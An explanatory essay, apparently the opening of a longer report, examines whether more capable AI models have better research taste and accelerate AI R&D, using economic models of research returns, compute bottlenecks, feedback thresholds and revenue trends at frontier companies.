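# Whether More Capable AI Models Have Better Research Judgement and Speed Up Their Own Improvement

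## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to check it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces better AI models. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of it. In 2026, the frontier companies, which build the most capable models, use their existing models for a good part of it. According to the *Technical primer*, a November 2026 explainer from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents (models that use tools to work through tasks in many steps) now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

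If models help to build better models, progress might feed on itself, and many forecasts of AI assume that it does. The assumption bundles together three claims about what happens from one generation of models to the next:

1. Better models bring in more money, and the money buys more compute (computing power) for their successors.
2. Better models have better research taste, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results.
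3. Better models do better when someone sets them to improve AI.

Any of these could hold without the others. A model could earn a lot of money answering customers' emails and be useless at choosing experiments. An agent with very little research taste can improve an AI system by trying a thousand variants and keeping the best one, while a model with excellent taste can't improve one without computers to run its experiments on.

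The links also work at different speeds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually waits on years of manufacturing and construction. So money turns into progress slowly, however much of it there is. (There is a lot. By their account the frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.)

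The chain can also break between one claim and the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where models improve at the narrow task of optimising AI R&D benchmarks but not at the broader tasks that have economic value. Claim 3 would then appear to hold on every test, but there would be no reason to expect money to follow.

### How a model gets better

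A frontier model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values, first to make the network predict text well and later to make it succeed at tasks. The model's quality depends mainly on training compute, data and algorithms.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to adjust the network's values. A single training run can take three months or more. Data used to mean text from the internet and demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues describe how companies now rely more, in mathematics and coding, on having models generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. Algorithms are the methods used, which include the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its values, and the way engineers select and mix the data.

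Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. The figure covers one old and rather easy target. They note that a fuller accounting would include what models can do with their training and allow for methods that help more at one scale than at another.

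AI companies find better algorithms mostly by experiment. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change will help, so they train small models with and without it and compare the results. These experiments use the same stock of chips that trains the next model and runs the current one for users. The computing power used to test ideas is called experiment compute, and it is often a large part of a company's total computing power.

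### One research cycle

An invented case shows the steps. A team notices that its model loses track of the beginning of long documents.

The team first chooses the problem, deciding that this weakness deserves a month's work ahead of a dozen others. Then they design the experiment. The researchers suspect that the training data has too few long documents, so they plan to train four small models on different shares of them. They add a fifth model that sees the same long documents with the passages shuffled, to test whether subject matter rather than length makes the difference. Someone then implements the plan by building the datasets and writing and debugging the training code. The cluster runs the experiment for two days. Finally, the team interprets the results. The model with the most long documents does best, but it also saw more published books than the others, so the team has to decide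 whether the improvement came from document length or from the books.

Implementation means writing, debugging and running code for an experiment that someone has already designed. Research taste is everything else apart from time spent waiting, and it includes problem selection and experimental taste. Problem selection means deciding which questions are worth working on. Experimental taste means deciding which experiments to run on a chosen problem and what to conclude from them.

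AISI's description of current practice matches this division fairly closely. AI does much of the implementation and people keep most of the judgement, although in some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. The online essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* offers one explanation. It mainly argues that research depends on taste and on coming up with ideas, and that nobody really knows how to train for those. Code is different because it either runs or crashes. Chan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this barrier will last, which is that agents in AI R&D can test a change quickly, observe the result and identify which changes speed up their own progress. That sounds right for experimental taste, since a run gives results in hours or days, but it is less convincing for problem selection, where it may take years to learn whether a choice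 was good.

### Why taste works like extra compute

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each have a cluster that can finish 20 runs a week. Ana needs 20 runs to establish a useful finding. Ben needs 10, because he designs better experiments and gives up on dead ends sooner. He therefore produces two findings a week to Ana's one, and she would need a second cluster to keep up. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method or researcher reduces the compute needed for the same result, so Ben's taste gives him a compute multiplier of 2.

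Suppose Ana now has an assistant that writes code ten times as fast as she does. If her cluster was already busy day and night, she still needs 20 runs and still gets one finding a week. Faster implementation helps only while chips are idle waiting for code. Taste matters so much in arguments about feedback because a company cannot double its chips overnight, but a model with better taste could help it get more findings from the chips it already has.

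The example overstates the value of taste in two ways. It counts runs, so it captures experimental taste but not problem selection, and Ben's multiplier doesn't help if nobody needs his findings. It also covers only experiment compute. Doubling the findings doesn't give the company more training compute or data.

For that reason, researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the effective output of human researchers, is larger than the resulting speed-up of AI progress. The blog post *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) illustrates the gap with the wartime atomic bomb project, where doubling the speed at which the Los Alamos physicists thought would not have halved the time needed to build a bomb. Economists express such relations as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. If the elasticity of AI progress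 to research output were a constant 0.5 (an invented figure), doubling the researchers' output would speed up progress by only about 40 per cent, and doubling the pace of progress would require a fourfold uplift.

### Good's argument, and four claims that people confuse

The idea that AI could improve itself is about as old as AI research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the computer scientist I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes explicit that this process repeats. One AI system creates a second, the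 second creates a third, and each is better at AI R&D than its maker.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. If the first redesign adds 10 points of capability on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, then every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, arguing that the explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input becomes a bottleneck.

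Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, extended Good's argument in the 2000s and popularised, and may well have coined, the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that he defines an intelligence explosion in terms of the return on cognitive investment, where thinking that goes into improving thought has to raise the return on further thinking of that kind. This improves on Good's version because one can try to measure a return.

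People have since used "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Ord uses it for everything from slight AI help to full automation, including cases where the gains die out, while AISI reserves it for the case where no human intervention is needed. The sense closest to Yudkowsky's lies between these two, with AI improving AI so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. People are making four different claims, whatever terms they use.

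*AI helps with AI research.* This is already true. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Such help does not establish much by itself, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips.

*AI R&D is fully automated.* The work no longer needs people, although a company might still employ them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter on automated AI R&D. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) draws from the letter the claim, among others, that those companies are close to full automation.

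*Acceleration is self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. The growth rate has to rise, so steady growth does not qualify, however fast it is. In the economists' models, the growth rate rises when one per cent more algorithmic efficiency leads to more than one per cent more new improvement. Progress that speeds up only because revenue bought more chips does not qualify either. Full automation can occur without self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas could get harder to find more quickly than the AI researchers improve. Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work, since the definition requires only that their number stop growing.

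*There is an intelligence explosion.* Chan and colleagues mean that years of progress happen in months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If automation made progress ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, two years of advances would take about ten weeks. That would be an explosion by the first definition, but it would not even be self-sustaining acceleration by the economists' stricter definitions. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential curve and still be finite at every date, and that to reach infinity in finite time, the time for each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink towards zero.

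Researchers disagree about how far along this list AI will go. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026, but many AI researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

### A scale for "better"

All three links speak of "better models", which calls for a measure of capability. The one that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calculations is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Most benchmarks are useful only for a while, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore stitched many of them together, using the models that had taken several. Their method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark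 a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits all of these at once so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Only differences between models are meaningful, because the units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

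A model's overall score on the index can hide differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score but reached 167 on software engineering. A high score is also weak evidence that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anthropic has an internal version of the index, AECI, which draws mostly on Anthropic's own benchmarks. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

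The first thing to check is how strong the feedback is, because all three links could hold and still be too weak to make progress accelerate. Money and compute come next, followed by research taste, which researchers measure by the experiments models choose, the predictions they make and the preferences they show. The next question is how well models do when people have them work on improving AI, first on tasks with a score to raise and then on open-ended research. Companies' reports of their own speed-up and the overall pace of AI progress are best left until later, since each combines the effects of the links, and a forecast depends on all of this evidence.

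## Working out how strong the feedback has to be

Economists have a standard model of how research turns into progress, which Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues begin by applying it to AI. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. The improvement that arrives each year is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to L^λ / A^β, so with a fixed staff and any β above zero, growth slows as the algorithms improve.

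In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research effort, as a β above zero predicts. AI is unlikely to be an exception. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already made and can't repeat: removing duplicated text from the training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

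### Adding AI to the loop

In Jones's equation only people do research. Cunningham and colleagues add a path that runs from algorithms to capability and back: better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. With staff, chips and data all fixed, acceleration sustains itself when

(direct effect of A on new improvement) + (effect of capability on new improvement) × (effect of A on capability) > 1.

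Each effect is an elasticity. The direct effect is 1 − β in Jones's equation, and the product is the strength of the AI loop. The sum of the two is the total elasticity, the percentage by which new improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

Two invented cases illustrate the threshold. In both, the direct effect is 0.4, and 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes a model 0.5 per cent more capable. If 1 per cent more capability adds 0.8 per cent to new improvement, the total elasticity is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the models are twice as useful to researchers, so that 1 per cent more capability adds 1.6 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.2.

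Now suppose that efficiency doubles. To double it again in the same time, improvement has to arrive twice as fast, since there is now twice as much to add. With a total elasticity of 0.8 it arrives only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 15 per cent longer. With 1.2 it arrives 2^1.2 = 2.30 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go like this:

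| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Total elasticity 0.8 | Total elasticity 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| 3rd | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| 6th | 24 months | 6 months |
| 11th | 48 months | 3 months |

AI still helps a great deal in the case where progress slows. Without the AI feedback loop, the total elasticity would be 0.4, and the sixth doubling would take eight years instead of two. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years if the elasticities never changed, so they would have to change before then. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the condition as local, meaning that a company can meet it one year but not the next.

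### Fifteen per cent against nine

Nobody has measured these elasticities one by one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore regroup the condition into three terms that are easier to match with data:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. When efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and they estimate that staff and experiment compute grew at about the same rate, which gives a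 return of 1.

For the last term, they compare models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same. One ECI point therefore takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, which, with a return of 1, takes roughly 15 per cent more research effort. So a one-point gain is enough to produce the next one only if it raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

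They found almost no evidence for the remaining term, the middle one. Their rough estimate starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own uplift from AI at about fourfold. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. This rate is below the 15 per cent needed, so by this estimate the loop has been too weak to sustain acceleration.

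Several of the problems with the 9 per cent estimate make it too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their uplift. Technical workers in another survey they cite reported an uplift of between 1.4 and 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Uplift also applies only to people's work, which is one input to research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by 1.6, or about 3 per cent per point. The fourfold figure and the 16 points are also for different AI models.

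Averaging, on the other hand, can understate the value of recent gains. Suppose uplift had reached only 1.5 times after the first 10 points and then rose to 4 times over the last 6. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last 6 points would be worth almost 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

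The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. One of the listed estimates, which counts every stage of training, puts that growth at tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. Another estimate gives 2.5-fold yearly growth for the first stage of training at frontier scale, which makes the threshold 18 per cent.

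So the comparison is weak evidence that feedback was too weak on average up to the spring of 2026, and almost no evidence about the months since. Two of the nine economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Ideas that get harder to find

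A return of exactly 1 is suspiciously convenient, and other estimates fall on both sides of it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with research effort, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Its central estimates are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, both with wide uncertainty. The older estimates that Tadepalli collects include one of 0.83 for computer chess.

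Counts of language papers leave out a lot of relevant work, though. For example, language models rely on a design feature called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also estimated the return using OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. With compute given a weight of two thirds, total inputs grew at about 1.15, while algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes the return 0.96. The estimate for the same kind of model is therefore either almost 2 or just under 1, depending on how one counts research effort. The OpenAI figure leaves out the academic research the company drew on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic inputs grew more slowly than the company's, in which case the true return would be higher.

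A constant return also requires that no part of the work hits a ceiling, and some parts clearly will. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip reaches 50 per cent of the chip's possible speed, engineers can double its performance only once more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts. For example, a training run might use half its compute on a process AI is good at improving and half on one it can't improve. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for the first half to zero, the run still needs half as much compute as before, and the spurt ends.

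### Whether thought can replace experiments

The past is also a poor guide because AI companies' staff and chips have grown together, whereas self-sustaining acceleration has to work while AI labour grows and the number of chips stays fixed. Whether that is possible depends on how well labour substitutes for experiment compute.

Imagine a company with 100 researchers and chips for 100 experiments at a time. If every experiment needs one researcher and every researcher needs one experiment, economists speak of fixed proportions. Adding 900 AI researchers then achieves nothing, because 900 of the thousand have no experiment to run. The main alternative is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which in this case could be

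research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3).

Here ten times the labour gives 2.15 times the research effort, and a thousand times the labour gives ten times the effort. Extra labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill estimate the exponent of two thirds from the share of research spending that goes on compute.

The elasticity of substitution covers these cases and everything between them. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to compute. It is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, enough of either input can stand in for the other. Below 1, research runs into a ceiling however much labour a company adds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out where the ceiling lies if compute and labour have equal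 weight:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress with unlimited labour and today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | no faster than today |
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | no ceiling |

A small error in the elasticity greatly changes the predicted limit on AI progress. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap AI progress at about six times its present pace. Forethought finds a ceiling below ten times implausible for AI. Unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the hopeless ones early. These are mostly matters of research taste, and they have no real equivalent in a factory. Applying the manufacturing estimate to AI is also statistically questionable, because economists estimate these elasticities where the ratio of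 labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and the AI case requires extrapolating them over many factors of ten.

That is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.7, but it does not show that the true value is near 1. The claim about the ceiling rests on the author's reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. The author is also far from certain that compute won't limit progress, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year.

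### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies themselves. They assembled 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. If companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes.

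They ran the test with two measures of compute. Using the amount of calculation, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can readily replace compute. Using the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

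The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and the largest models take a hundred times more compute to train. An experiment at one per cent of frontier scale then costs ten times as much as it did. Now suppose a company shifts its budget from staff to compute. Based on the price of compute, it seems to be replacing expensive staff time with something cheaper. Based on the price of experiments, it is spending a larger share of its budget on them even though they have become more expensive, which suggests that staff cannot easily replace them.

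Better statistics would not settle which version is right, and the data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments by assumption, and they warn that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of its research and training compute.

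The higher estimate is also less secure than it looks. Whitfill and Wu report similar results in all their checks, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. The new figure is below 1, though not statistically distinguishable from it. I would not change a forecast much because of either number.

Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of experiments cannot grow, acceleration sustains itself only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers could have set off the acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

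Forethought replies that the number of experiments can grow. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result lets a company run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. If better algorithms double both the AI researchers and the experiments, research effort doubles too, even if the two must be used in fixed proportions. The online essay *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* notes that a substitution formula describes one moment, so it can't show whether accumulated ideas will make the same chips more productive later.

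The reply fails if only experiments near the frontier are informative, because better algorithms enlarge the frontier model and the experiments in the same proportion. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, making near-frontier experiments scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a strong argument against strict fixed proportions, but a weaker one against a milder bottleneck, because companies were adding researchers quickly over the same years, which may have made up for the scarcer experiments.

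Small experiments could also give misleading results. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, which suggests that some improvements help only with a lot of training compute. If the number of chips stopped growing, such improvements would soon stop helping. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept buying chips, and with a fixed number of chips researchers would look for a different kind of algorithm.

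### Why automating every researcher may not be enough

Suppose AI takes over all research labour. An algorithm that makes models twice as cheap to run then doubles the number of AI researchers on the same chips. Whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research multiplied by the weight of labour in research effort. If labour is all that matters, a return above 1 is enough. With fixed proportions and no growth in experiments, no return is high enough unless ideas get easier to find. With the Cobb-Douglas formula above, labour has a weight of one third, so the return has to exceed 3:

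| Field | Return to research | One third of it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |

Every result in the last column is below 1. Ho and Whitfill draw the same conclusion from their own estimates, although the top of their range for language models, 3.21, would just exceed the threshold. Full automation could therefore produce a large one-time jump in the pace of progress, followed by a slowdown.

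Tadepalli asks instead what happens while automation is still incomplete, and finds that two things have to improve fast enough. One is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the other is the amount of research that each chip yields on those tasks. If only the yield improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If only the share of tasks improves, the company spreads the same chips over more work and gains no AI labour. (Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the one behind the equation, likewise makes AI's effect on research depend on its share of tasks, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks.)

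Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for yield per chip and 3.45 for the share of tasks. Each has to exceed 1, and both did in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing that uncertainty about how fast models get cheaper to run matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

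The 3.45 figure is somewhat doubtful. It is derived from METR's time horizon, assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. At the recent pace of doubling, more than 90 per cent of the remaining work would be automated every year.

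Anthropic's account of its own work suggests a slower pace. The share of that work that AI completes under high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. At that rate, AI would take over roughly half of the remaining human work each year, and Tadepalli's formula would give a return of about 1. The two measures differ, since a company may not yet use AI for everything AI can do, but the margin is smaller than 3.45 suggests. The model also leaves out experiment compute and counts better-than-human research taste only as a gain in yield.

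Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a more dramatic result by including other fields of research and the extra output that funds more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough.

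### Work that has to happen in order

Adding researchers cannot shorten a job whose steps must happen in sequence. If a development cycle takes twelve months, three of them for a training run, infinitely fast researchers could cut it to no less than three months. Jones's equation has no such limit. Its exponent λ makes each extra researcher less productive, but an unlimited number would still produce unlimited progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not do that in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments. They describe a modified equation in which the current state of algorithms limits how much new research can achieve, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

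Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also treats months-long training runs as one of two main obstacles, alongside fixed compute for experiments. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks plausible workarounds exist.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into the feedback loop. The central quantity is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

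reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that reaches the next model) / increase in difficulty.

Suppose an improvement could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and makes it into the next model. If the next improvement is 2 per cent harder to find, the reproduction number is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the effect shrinks with each cycle. If the company gets better at using what its models produce, so that 80 per cent of the gain survives, the number becomes 2.4 / 2 = 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the models are no cleverer.

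The threshold of 1 closely resembles the one Cunningham and colleagues derive, but Burtsev's treatment of time also limits the speed of growth. However many chips and researchers a company has, the effect of an improvement cannot grow faster than the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of the cycle. With a six-month cycle, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double if the reproduction number is 1.2, and at least six months if it is 2. A company that has just crossed the threshold might therefore see nothing unusual for some time.

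Rapid progress is also poor evidence that a company's reproduction number has passed 1. Extra chips and staff speed up both the gains and the rise in difficulty, so progress can be very fast even when the number is below 1. The number can also rise above 1 and then fall back as a line of research runs out, until a new kind of architecture or training method opens another.

Burtsev also shows that companies can cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and an improvement at either one adds another 0.5 at its rival, through published papers, shared tools or people changing jobs. Their combined reproduction number is 1.2. A calibration based on uplift inside Anthropic could miss this effect. But nobody has measured how much of one company's progress reaches another, and Burtsev chose the values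 in the simulations to illustrate the possibilities.

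## Checking whether better models bring more money and compute to research

The threshold in the last section applies to a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing, and no frontier company is in that position. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. If better models bring in the money for those chips, progress has a feedback loop through compute as well as the one through algorithms.

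For this loop to work, a better model has to raise revenue or investors' confidence. The company then has to spend the resulting money on chips and use enough of them for research, and the research has to produce a better model.

### A feedback loop that runs through money

Cunningham and colleagues extend their model so that capability raises economic output, which pays for more compute and data. Output can mean a whole country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. With money included, progress speeds up when

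contribution of the AI loop + contribution of extra training compute and data + contribution of extra research compute > 1.

Research compute here covers both experiments and running AI researchers.

The invented company in the last section had a total elasticity of 0.8, so its progress slowed down. In this version of the condition, its AI loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.67. Suppose 1 per cent more capability brings in 0.5 per cent more revenue, and chip purchases rise in proportion. If 1 per cent more training compute makes the model 0.5 per cent more capable, training contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 1 per cent more research compute adds 0.3 per cent to new improvement, research contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.125. The sum is 1.04, so the extra revenue is just enough to make progress accelerate, though not in the self-sustaining sense.

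Nobody knows the real values. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on how much capability raises output across the economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

The condition also doesn't account for how long each round takes. The economic loop is the slower one because chips, memory, buildings and power take time to supply, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calibration.

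### Customers compare models with their rivals

Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Meanwhile, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose at a fairly steady 14 points a year. Either each point became worth more to customers, or something other than capability, such as better products, caused much of the revenue growth.

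The link looks much weaker for individual companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the latest figures from Anthropic's filing for its public offering. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent.

In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, and asked whether Anthropic could keep its pace after catching up. Anthropic's growth has since slowed to 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to 4.7-fold a year, most of the way down to OpenAI's rate.

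Anthropic's models did not get worse in this period. Claude Opus 4.8 scored a point higher on the ECI than Opus 4.7. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) nevertheless links the slower quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with others in practical use. People disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, a company's revenue depends heavily on how its model compares with the alternatives, and models can improve across the industry without raising any one company's revenue.

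OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below its internal target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes these figures from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which partly blamed the poor reception of the company's newest model. Revenue had grown by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

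The stall shows that a strong model does not guarantee growth, since GPT-6.2 is one of the most capable on the market. It is weaker evidence that customers no longer pay for capability. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2 and preferred a rival company's model for coding, which suggests that customers still care about quality but don't judge it by benchmarks. GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it cannot explain the lack of growth in October. Two months is also a short time, and OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

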